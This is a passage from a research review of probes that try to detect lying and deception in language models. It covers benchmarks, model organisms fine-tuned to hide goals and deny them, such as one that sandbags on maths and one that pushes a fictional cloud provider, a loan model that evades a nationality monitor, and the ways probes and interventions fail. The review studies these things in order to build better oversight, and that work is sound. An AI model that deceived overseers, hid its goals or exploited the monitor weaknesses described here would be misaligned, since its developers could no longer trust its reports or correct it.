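The largest gain was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie about things they know. The AUROC was 0.374 with the original prompts and 0.697 with the prompts about lying under pressure. A value below 0.5 means the original probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The same error appears in one of the researchers' examples, where a model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. The original probe flagged the model's truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies did not. The original probe may have responded to the pressure in the prompt rather than to the model's answer.

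The 0.797 overestimates what a developer would get, because the researchers chose the best probe for each data set after seeing its test scores. They checked how much this mattered by choosing a probe on one half of a data set and testing all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the differences between probes were partly real. They also generated new data for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the original one on 12 of 16 kinds and was among the best three on 8, compared with 3 expected by chance.

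Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC across 2,000 probes. The choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%, and the layer 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent, not the content of what the model says.

These percentages would be about the same if the probes detected the wording of the prompts rather than deception. The examples in each training pair differ only in their prompts, so the prompts largely determine the direction the probe learns. The specialized probes' success on new data is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, because those prompts used different words. But the new data also came from models instructed to deceive in a particular way, so this evidence does not extend to lies told without instruction.

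Even the best specialized probes did much worse than probes trained directly on each test set, which had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The directly trained probes may have found better signs of deception, or they may have learned features specific to each data set.

### Detecting the instruction itself

Kumar argues that the probes that scored failed lies highly could still serve as "intent monitors", which warn when a model has been instructed to deceive, even if its latest answer is true. For example, if a company told its sales assistant to mislead customers, the assistant might give several honest answers before its first lie, so an early warning would be useful. However, Kumar notes that the monitor couldn't identify which answers were false.

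Developers who can read a model's activations can usually read its prompt too, so they could look there for an instruction to say something false. A probe would be more useful when the instruction is indirect or buried in a long document, where a text classifier might miss it. To show this, researchers would have to compare probes with text classifiers on disguised instructions. A probe that detects any instruction to say something false would also flag sarcasm and party games, as both probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did. Because deceptive conversations are rare, these false alarms could easily outnumber correct detections.

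The defence does not cover a model that deceives for its own reasons, because the probe would have no instruction to detect. Cooney's results on models trained to lie also suggest that success on prompted lies may not carry over to other lies. More varied data may help. *Telling FIBS*, for example, trained its probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. But if the added lies are all requested, every deceptive example will still include an instruction to lie. The training data would also need lies told without an instruction, and cases where the model disobeys an instruction to lie.

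## Whether models have beliefs and intentions to detect

To collect lies that models tell without being instructed to, researchers need a way to tell when a model is lying, and a false answer isn't enough to show that. On the usual account, a liar asserts something they believe is false and intends to mislead the listener. Someone who sincerely says that Sydney is the capital of Australia is only mistaken, and an actor who says it on stage isn't trying to mislead anyone.

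Deception is broader than lying because it doesn't require a false assertion. Berger gives the traditional definition, on which a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief that he believes to be false. Whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions is questionable, so Berger adds a definition that doesn't require them. On this definition, a system deceives if its behaviour causes false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals.

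A probe could track only two of these parts, the model's belief and its intention. Truth probes are meant to detect the first, and deception probes the second. The assertion is already in the text, and whether the listener ends up with a false belief is a fact about the listener that can't be read from the model's activations. If models have neither beliefs nor intentions, a high score can't be a valid measure of deception in the traditional sense.

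### What a score of 0.99 on cities would show

Suppose a truth probe has an AUROC of 0.99 on statements such as "Tripoli is in Libya". This score does not establish whether the model represents the truth of these statements, or the separate question of whether it believes them.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) starts from the idea that the word "representation" is used to explain what a model does. In one example, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explains the error only if some activations carry information about parts of speech, the model uses that information for the task, and the activations can misrepresent a word's part of speech. Harding therefore proposes three conditions for a representation: information, use and the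 possibility of misrepresentation. She regards them as building blocks for a theory, not a complete definition.

The city probe's score is good evidence for the first condition, at least on this kind of statement. It doesn't show whether the model uses the information, which depends on the task. A model might use it when labeling statements as true or false but not when planning a journey.

Because a model can represent something false as true, its mistakes can help test whether a probe tracks what it treats as true. Suppose the model tells users that Tripoli is in Egypt. If the activations represent what the model treats as true, the probe should give "Tripoli is in Egypt" a high score, and correcting the activations should correct the answer. But the researcher's labels come from a map, so that high score would count as an error. A probe that perfectly tracked what the model treats as true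 would therefore have an AUROC below 1 if the model was wrong about some cities. An AUROC of 0.99 isn't enough to tell whether the remaining errors are the model's or the probe's, but comparing them with the model's own wrong answers would help distinguish the two.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) has nearly the same information condition and a related use condition, but drops the misrepresentation condition. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representations need not include misrepresentation. It also objects to tying the conditions to a task, because the resulting claims are less general. Generality matters for safety probes because developers want to know what a score means in untested situations.

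In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what would make a representation count as a belief. Economists can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. A model can't receive the dollar and may not want it, but researchers can read and change its activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs there. They argue for four standards (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

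A model's beliefs should be mostly accurate on easy subjects, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why it performs well. Philosophers make a similar assumption when interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, and start with obvious matters such as whether it is raining. The city probe does well by this standard. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, where "true" coincides with properties such as "believed by most Westerners".

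Coherence requires a probe's scores to be logically consistent. If it scores "Tripoli is in Libya" as true, it should score the negation as false, and it should give "Tripoli is in Libya and Rome is in Italy" the same score with the halves swapped. Otherwise it would be unclear what the model believes about Tripoli. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the probe should score only one of "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" as true. However, a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent, so coherence alone can't show that a probe detects the model's own beliefs.

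Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs works for cities, plants and numbers. This matters in practice because researchers measure beliefs to learn about subjects on which they don't already know the answer. If a model tracked truth in a different way for each subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it has beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They add that better methods might find a common pattern where simple linear probes find none.

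Use is the hardest standard to test, because a belief leads to no particular behaviour without a goal. True beliefs help both an honest adviser and a deceiver, for example, although the two say different things. In one test case, a model advises someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using the belief. Similarly, pushing the activations for "Tripoli is in Libya" towards falsity might make the model recommend the wrong currency. Use is easier to test for grammar, because changing "People" from plural to singular in the activations should change the next word from "are" to "is".

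The 0.99 score therefore supports Harding's information condition and partly supports the accuracy standard. Marks and Tegmark's city probes provide stronger evidence because they also worked on Spanish translations and because their directions changed the model's true-or-false labels. This is reasonable evidence that the model has something like beliefs about simple facts. But none of the four standards concerns intention, so a model could meet them all without trying to mislead anyone.

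### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, by which they mean systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Chughtai also co-wrote the study that introduced the instructed-pairs and role-play probes, so the criticism comes partly from within that line of work.

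Smith and colleagues borrow a comparison from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that wants to play in the garden may whine at the door and make its owner think it needs the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs to give the opponent a false belief. An observer can distinguish the dog from the poker player by checking what happens when the trick stops working. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit.

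By this test, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably resembles the dog, and Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about sleeper agents. They also discuss a model that summarizes loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to conceal its reasons or just acquired a habit of harsher wording.

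Role-play makes intention even harder to establish. In a scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. When researchers asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. Telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. The researchers acknowledge that asking about realism may have drawn attention to the fiction, but the model had described its posture and gaze before they asked.

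The insider-trading test has a similar weakness, because the model plays a trading bot called Alpha with an elaborate persona. The instructed-pairs probe scored well on that test, but it may have been detecting the character's deception rather than the model's own.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Under questioning, Gemini kept saying it was Qwen unless they gave it convincing evidence otherwise or used something close to a jailbreak. Telling it to "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect. They conclude that the plain statement had apparently changed Gemini's belief, and that its claim to be Qwen was therefore honest. A researcher who had established in an earlier conversation that the model was Gemini would have labelled the same claim a lie.

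In another case, a user says that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses will help him make a bioweapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. It seems to have been refusing in the format the user demanded, since a model trying to deceive him would be unlikely to tell him so. Smith and colleagues allow that it may have been trying to deceive and failed to suppress the explanation. The prompt comes from an early version of a data set that its developers have since made less heavy-handed.

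These cases are hard partly because beliefs and goals are usually inferred together. An observer who knows what an animal wants can infer what it believes from its actions, and food, safety and mating are good guesses about what it wants. Nobody has an equally good list for language models. Their beliefs also shift with the prompt, and a chatbot's only actions are its words, so an observer has little chance of seeing it act against what it says. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents that write code or use tools, because what these agents do can contradict what they say.

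Gupta and colleagues make a similar point about intention, noting that the same output could come from an ambiguous instruction, the continuation of a story, a habit that training rewarded or a real internal goal. Labels can also be poor for more ordinary reasons. They audited DeceptionBench, a benchmark with a claimed 97.1% agreement with human judges, and found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to judge the answers.

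Smith and colleagues think strategic deception can be identified in principle, and they don't claim that models never deceive. They accept that a probe trained on reflexes or role-play might generalize to strategic deception, but they object that nobody can currently check whether it does.

### Lies without an intention

Researchers could avoid the question of intention by trying to detect only statements that the model takes to be false. Kretschmar and colleagues defined lying this way in Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark of lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. Its seven settings vary the model's reason for lying and the subject of the lie. According to Cooney, linear probes and a method based on follow-up questions both had balanced accuracy near chance in many of these settings.

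The definition still requires the model to have a belief. *Telling FIBS* describes models trained to answer true-or-false questions wrongly when the prompt begins with a male first name, an afternoon or evening time, or a formal greeting. Such a model may know its answer is false, but Smith and colleagues point out that this kind of training might instead teach a model that the trigger changes which answer is right.

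Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested seven types of probe on four of the benchmark's settings. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression on two models, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-2-27B. The early layer is a fifth of the way through the model and the later one two-thirds. The probes in the "same setting" columns were trained on half the examples from the setting they were tested on, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

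| What counts as a lie | Mistral, early layer | Mistral, later layer | Mistral, same setting | Gemma, later layer | Gemma, same setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a false claim about itself, as instructed | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
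| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.79 |

The probes transferred best in the one setting where the prompt explicitly tells the model to convince the user of something false. In the last setting, the Mistral probes mostly gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Kretschmar and colleagues had found a similar pattern on Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.12.

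Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of a plain fabrication is the inverse of its representation of a false denial about hazardous knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the probes may be detecting admissions or denials rather than lies, since every lie in this setting is a denial and an honest answer would usually admit to the knowledge. A probe that gave high scores to admissions of something harmful would rank honest answers above lies. The probe with an AUROC of 0.95 could have used the same cue by giving high scores to denials. Researchers could test this by comparing these lies with honest denials about things the model doesn't know.

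More elaborate probes did not solve the problem. One used separate directions for truth and negation, as Bürger and colleagues had proposed, but scored only 0.14 and 0.15 on Mistral's denials of hazardous knowledge. Sparse autoencoder features gave no consistent improvement on Gemma.

Moustafa and colleagues also varied the kinds of lies in the training data. For Mistral's false claims about itself, exaggerations gave the best probe at the early layer and fabrications at the later one. For its denials of hazardous knowledge, omissions worked best at both layers. A mixture of all three was never best. The researchers tried only two layers and did no significance tests, so small differences between kinds of lies may be noise. The gap between 0.84 and 0.13 is much less likely to be noise.

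The narrow definition would also change what counts as a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues counted sarcastic remarks as honest, but a model that sarcastically calls the Mona Lisa unknown presumably believes that statement is false, so a perfect detector of known falsehoods should flag it. Fiction is less clear, and Smith and colleagues note that a fictional sentence arguably isn't false. Developers who used such a detector would need another way to separate lies that matter from jokes and stories.

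### Misleading with the truth

A detector of known falsehoods would also miss deception that uses true statements. Berger's example is the American perjury case of Samuel Bronston, who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but it suggested that he had never had a personal account, which was false.

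To find out whether models can do the same, Berger wrote 97 questions, each with three possible answers: an honest one, a lie, and a misleading one that was not false. Berger told each model to deceive without lying. The table shows how many times each model chose the third kind of answer. Guessing would give about 32. Some prompts included two worked examples.

| Model | Misleading answers, no examples | Misleading answers, two examples |
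|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-IT | 50 | 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34 | 67 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 16 | 22 |

Gemma and Llama could pick out true but misleading statements when asked, at least when given examples, while Mistral chose the honest answer most often. Berger accepts that the models may have been role-playing or reacting to cues, so the results are evidence that models can select misleading statements rather than that they intend to mislead.

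The next table gives the full results for Berger's truth probes, including the share of honest answers that they wrongly flagged.

| Model | Training statements | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | On their own | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama | In dialogues | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Mistral | On their own | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral | In dialogues | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |
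| Gemma | On their own | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma | In dialogues | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |

Berger tested the probes trained on separate statements by giving them answers without the questions, so they could not detect that an answer was misleading. If they tracked only truth, they should have flagged misleading answers about as often as honest ones, but they flagged misleading answers two to three times as often. They may have responded to the more roundabout wording of the misleading answers.

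On dialogues, the Mistral probe flagged misleading truths more often than lies, which a pure truth probe should not do. That probe was only 61% accurate on ordinary held-out statements, so its results deserve less weight. All these tests measured how probes score deceptive text when a model processes answers that Berger supplied, so they don't show how probes score a model that is deceiving someone.

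Follow-up questions could catch some of what the narrow target misses, but only if the examiner suspects what is being concealed. Smith and colleagues suggest questioning a model after an evaluation to check whether it considers its own answers false. If the examiner had asked Bronston whether he had ever held a personal account, Bronston would have had to admit it, lie or avoid the question again.

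### Belief as a way of predicting behaviour

Another reply uses a less demanding definition of belief and intention. On the functional view, which Smith and colleagues themselves adopt, a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it has that belief helps predict its behavior. Users reason this way when they say that a model is confused because it thinks they are using a different programming tool. Researchers can then test whether a model is deceiving someone by changing what the listener already knows or could find out, and checking whether the model changes what it says accordingly.

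This view is less precise about what the model believes. Someone who says he left his keycard at home might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house, and his behaviour at the office fits all three. Similarly, several accounts of a model's beliefs and goals may predict its answers equally well, and there may be no further fact about which is correct.

The larger problem for probes is that a functional belief need not correspond to any particular pattern of activations. Smith and colleagues draw an analogy with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, even though each one may result from the program's general search, with no component that represents discovered attacks. If a model's deception worked like this, calling it deceptive would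 be correct and useful, but a probe might have no consistent signal to detect. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards avoid this problem by requiring an internal representation, but they may exclude models whose behaviour is best explained by beliefs.

For now, models' written reasoning can supply clearer labels. In 2025, Smith and colleagues judged that models attempting complex deception usually stated their plan in their reasoning. But if every labelled example of deception contains a stated plan, a probe could learn to detect the statement. Its score would not show whether it could detect a model that deceived without writing down its plan.

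Berger proposes a target closer to deception itself, namely answers that the model represents as giving the listener a false belief. To find them, researchers would train probes for what the model takes to be true and for what it takes the listener to believe. In principle, this would cover lies and misleading truths but leave out jokes the model expects the listener to understand. The method works only if the model has both representations and uses them when it deceives, which Berger says remains unclear. The probes would also have to distinguish causing a false belief from noticing one, since a model that corrects a user's mistake must represent the mistake too.

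## Tests of what a probe reads inside the model

Most of the tests so far change the text and keep the model the same, so some difference in the text, rather than deception, could always explain a high score. Researchers can also keep the text the same and change the model. If two models give the same answer to the same question, and only one of them is lying, the wording can't explain why a probe scores them differently. Researchers can also change the activations directly and check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

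### One denial, two models

FAR.AI tried the first approach in *Telling FIBS*. Its probes target what the paper calls knowing falsehoods. As in Liars' Bench, all that matters is that the model believes its statement is false, so a knowing falsehood can even happen to be true. Any one of three kinds of evidence is enough to show that a model believes a statement:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a software tool.
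- The model asserts the statement once researchers remove the pressure to deny it.
- The model predicts some of its training data well, and could do so only by treating the statement as true.

The first kind is easy to label because the transcript itself shows that the assistant contradicted something. The 163,016 training transcripts consist of such cases and of false statements about well-known facts. About three quarters of them add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to an existing conversation. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, and the reverse holds for "No", so, as with Tripoli and Libya, a linear probe can't get the label by adding up separate clues.

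For a harder test, the researchers used eight model organisms, all versions of Qwen3.6-27B fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Seven of them came from Cooney. In one comparison, two organisms denied the same goal, which only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, but a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

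Here each label comes from a different model organism, so a probe could succeed by detecting any difference between the two. The main evaluation avoids this problem by comparing each organism's denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it doesn't have.

The probe in this evaluation is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. The researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the probe's score after the reply "No" from its score after "Yes". As a baseline without a probe, they measured how strongly the organism leaned towards admitting a lie when asked the same question. The last column shows the share of lies the probe caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 2% of the organism's honest denials.

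| What the organism conceals | Probe's AUROC | Baseline's AUROC | Lies caught by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Deflecting requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praising Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Inventing citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Favouring itself in comparisons of AI systems | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
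| Assuming that the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assuming that the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforming on maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

On five of the eight organisms, the unrounded AUROCs range from 0.904 to 0.997. An ensemble of linear probes did almost as well, with a median of 0.90 compared with 0.91 for the neural network, so the results don't depend on the neural network computing the answer itself.

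The baseline's median was also 0.91. This supports the claim that the organisms distinguish their lies from their honest denials, because the baseline is untrained and so can't have learned a shortcut. But it also suggests that the probe may be detecting how likely the organism is to admit the lie when asked. In that case, developers could get much the same information by asking the question and looking at the probabilities of the two replies.

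### A false denial or a familiar goal

An organism's denial of its own goal differs from its denials of other goals in more than truth. Fine-tuning taught the organism about its own goal, so any question about that goal may produce unusual activations. As with the sleeper agents, a very salient feature can produce a high AUROC even if it overlaps only slightly with the probe's direction.

Subtracting the scores guards against the simplest version of this explanation. Suppose a linear probe scores a lie at 3 after "Yes" and at 1 after "No", a difference of 2. If familiarity with the goal adds 2 to both scores, they become 5 and 3, and the difference is still 2. Familiarity could then raise the difference only if its effect depended on the reply. The neural network probe doesn't simply add up features, so the effect of familiarity may not cancel completely.

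The Bird Labs model organism provides a more direct control. FAR.AI trained it to recommend Bird Labs when its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer, and to behave like the original model when they described a free customer. On held-out questions about graphics processors, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers in 158 of 159 cases and never to free ones. It told both groups that it had no such goal, so changing one word in the instructions changed whether that denial was a lie.

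For enterprise customers, the probe separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. For free customers, the AUROC was 0.745, and the probe flagged only 2% of Bird Labs denials, compared with 94% for enterprise customers. The model's weights and the goal were the same in both cases, so familiarity can't explain most of the difference. If the probe tracked only falsehood, and the model really believed that it had no goal when talking to free customers, the AUROC for those customers should have been about 0.5. Familiarity may explain part of the gap between 0.5 and 0.745.

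The customer's status also determines whether the goal is active, so the probe may be detecting an active hidden goal rather than a false statement about it. Researchers could test this by having the organism tell the truth about an active goal. FAR.AI trained it to do so when a user supplies a password, and it admitted the goal to enterprise customers in 99 of 100 attempts. Those admissions are true, so the probe should give them low scores unless it is detecting the active goal.

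The maths organism is harder to interpret. *Telling FIBS* argues that the probe may be right and that the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked. In its reasoning, the organism tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform, not that it actually underperforms. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. But the denial then contradicts part of the transcript, which makes it more like the falsehoods the probe was trained on.

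Cooney's checks also seem to count against this explanation. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, the strongest sign of a general belief among the organisms Cooney tested this way. They could still fail to recall that belief when asked about it directly. But no result can count against a probe if researchers conclude that a belief is absent whenever the probe misses it.

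### Lies about politics and hints

*Telling FIBS* also tested probes on falsehoods that nobody had planted for the experiment. The researchers asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions that such models often answer falsely. A Claude model judged the answers, and the test included only those that were clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. All four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

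These lies are more natural than the model organisms' lies, but their text also differs from that of the honest answers. Claude could label the answers from their content, so an informed reader wouldn't need the activations to tell them apart. The probes may also have responded to evasive or official-sounding language. Excluding borderline answers also made the task easier.

In another test, the researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, and hinted at a different answer. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. A "yes" was false only if the model had followed the hint. The neural-network probe was nearly perfect on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, and so was the baseline without a probe. But the false replies all followed answers that matched the hint. If the hint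 was still in the transcript, a probe could have detected that match instead of the falsehood.

### The earlier negative result

Cooney found that probes did badly on lies that models had been trained to tell. The median balanced accuracy of a copy of the instructed-pairs probe was 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on trained ones. For a second probe, which Cooney trained on replies to the question "did you lie in the last message?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

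The two papers' results are closer than these figures suggest. Both of Cooney's probes had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the organisms, so a poorly placed threshold explains part of their low accuracy. FAR.AI's probe caught a median of 40% of lies at its 2% false-positive threshold, which gives a balanced accuracy of about (0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69, not far above 0.65. A looser threshold would probably raise this figure, but FAR.AI set the threshold using each organism's own honest denials, which a developer might not have.

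AUROC could have risen from 0.75 to 0.91 because of better probes and more varied training data, or because of a cleaner test. FAR.AI kept only lies that a monitor could identify from the organism's written reasoning, and only honest denials that the monitor did not flag. It also used organisms built on only one of Cooney's two base models and added the Bird Labs organism, on which the probe did best.

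Cooney also tried to find out why the probes failed by prompting the original models to behave like the organisms that conceal the user's gender. The copied probe still did badly, so this kind of lie was difficult for it even without fine-tuning. The second probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop in accuracy on the organisms.

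Organisms like these also have a limitation that better probes can't remove. To label a denial as a lie, researchers need evidence that the model believes the opposite, and finding that evidence is already a kind of lie detection. They can test probes only on lies that some other method can expose. Cooney looked for evidence in written reasoning and indirect tasks, such as asking the model to translate a sentence whose French grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Researchers using this approach would have to leave out a model that concealed its belief in all such settings.

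Cooney distinguishes a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that they will be a useful part of a larger audit, even if they detect only something correlated with lying. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. FAR.AI's results make the weak hope more plausible, but the strong one still looks distant because a probe that misses 60% of lies provides little assurance when it detects none.

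### Changing the activations

None of these comparisons shows that a model uses the information a probe detects. To test that, researchers intervene on the activations. Ablation removes whatever lies along a direction, and steering adds more of it. If h is the activation vector, d is a direction of length 1 and α is the size of the push, then:

ablation: h − (h·d)d

steering: h + αd

For example, if h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4), and steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4). If the model relies on information along d, its output should change.

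A model might not use information that a probe can detect perfectly. Klein makes this point, citing Ravichander and colleagues (2021) and Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026), among others. Information that was useful in an earlier layer, for example, can remain in the residual stream after the model has finished using it.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines a simple case in which a model has to track which nested brackets are open in order to close them correctly. Probes could detect the depth of nesting even on sequences unlike the training data, but removing the activations the probes relied on had almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

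A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping in activations from another image for the parts that showed the objects changed the model's answer, although probes could detect little about the count. In the final layer, probes could detect the count from those parts, but the same kind of swap no longer changed the answer.

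Unused information is a particular problem for lie detection because a model can encode the correct answer and still make a mistake without lying. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) applied the model's own output layer to its earlier activations and found that the correct answer was readable there in 23% to 42% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. A detector that treated every such case as a lie would mistake a failure to retrieve the answer for concealment.

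### Predicting and steering

The best direction for predicting a behaviour can also differ from the best one for changing it. Gupta and colleagues attribute this finding to Wattenberg and Viégas (2024). For example, suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to the activations and an unrelated feature adds (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) predicts the concept perfectly because the unrelated feature contributes 0 to the score. The direction (1, 0), which is the one to add when changing the concept, predicts it less well because the unrelated feature adds 1 to the score.

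For steering, (1, 0) is the better direction because adding it changes only the concept. Adding (1, −1), the best predictor, adds the concept twice and subtracts the unrelated feature once, since 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1). Marks and Tegmark gave a similar explanation for the weak effect of their logistic regression directions.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a truth probe's direction affect the model's answers. They told Gemma 2 9B Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and used Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 components, then ranked these by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in them.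 Only two components ranked in the top 16 on both lists.

They then removed different sets of components and counted how many answers changed. "Shared" components ranked high on both lists, and they used a longer cut-off to find 16 of these. The last column shows how much the probe's score changed relative to its original size.

| What the researchers removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
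|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | not given |
| 16 components chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 shared components | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 components most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 components to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random components | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The components most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as far as the shared components did, but changed half as many answers. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses. Accounting for how active each component was worked much better. The study covers one layer of one model, so the exact figures may not hold for other layers or models.

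The probe's direction has some effect, but removing all of it left about 82% of the answers unchanged. Removing the shared components did not make the model honest either. In a test on 800 statements, the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the components control the output in a consistent direction.

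That count exaggerates the asymmetry, because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements and had few "False" answers to change. About 12% of its "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of its "False" ones. The components still seem to make the model more likely to answer "True". If the model had been computing whether each statement was true and then reversing the answer, removing the truth information should have made it guess, bringing accuracy closer to 50%.

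### Why interventions don't settle the question

An intervention may fail even when the model uses the information the probe reads. The push may be too small or at the wrong token, or the model may keep a second copy of the information elsewhere. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recovered truth perfectly from the activations, but small pushes along the fitted direction had no effect in two of its setups. Pushing every example the same way can also help some answers and harm others, which leaves the average unchanged. To check for this, the paper also ran a version in which the correct labels determined the direction of each push.

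*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows why researchers should check that a steering intervention works before interpreting its results. The study pushed activations towards a different answer at the position where the model was about to answer, where steering should have worked if it worked anywhere. The push changed none of 400 answers, so the paper drew no conclusion from its steering results about whether the model used the decoded information.

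A probe may be accurate even if a well-designed intervention on what it reads doesn't change the model's output. Moving the needle of a fuel gauge doesn't change how much fuel is in the tank, but the gauge may still be correct. Similarly, a deception probe could respond to a reliable by-product of deception that has no further effect on the output.

A successful intervention shows that the direction can affect the output, but not what the direction represents. As in the removal experiments by Kumar, Tan and Sharma, the effect may come from something else mixed into the probe's direction, such as a topic. Or the intervention may bypass the model's usual route to the behaviour, as with the backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. Researchers therefore need discriminant evidence, for example from edits that change the topic but not the deception.

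*Representation Without Control* (2026) found information in Gemma's activations that steering could not exploit. It treats the model's behaviour, what a probe can detect and what an intervention can control as three separate standards of evidence, so a result that meets one doesn't necessarily meet the others.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Gupta and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of evidence, according to what researchers want to claim:

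- **Behavioural evidence** shows what a model does. For example, it gives false answers at a certain rate under stated conditions.
- **Functional evidence** shows that the behaviour has a consequence that matters for safety, such as misleading people, and that this holds across reasonable changes in prompts and users.
- **Causal-mechanistic evidence** shows why the behaviour occurs. It requires interventions and tests of other explanations.

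A study does not have to gather these kinds of evidence in order. Behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring a model, while functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting its use. Gupta and colleagues reserve causal evidence mainly for safety arguments that have to hold in new conditions. Their example of good causal evidence is a 2024 study in which removing a direction associated with refusal made several models stop refusing harmful requests, with little change in their general abilities.

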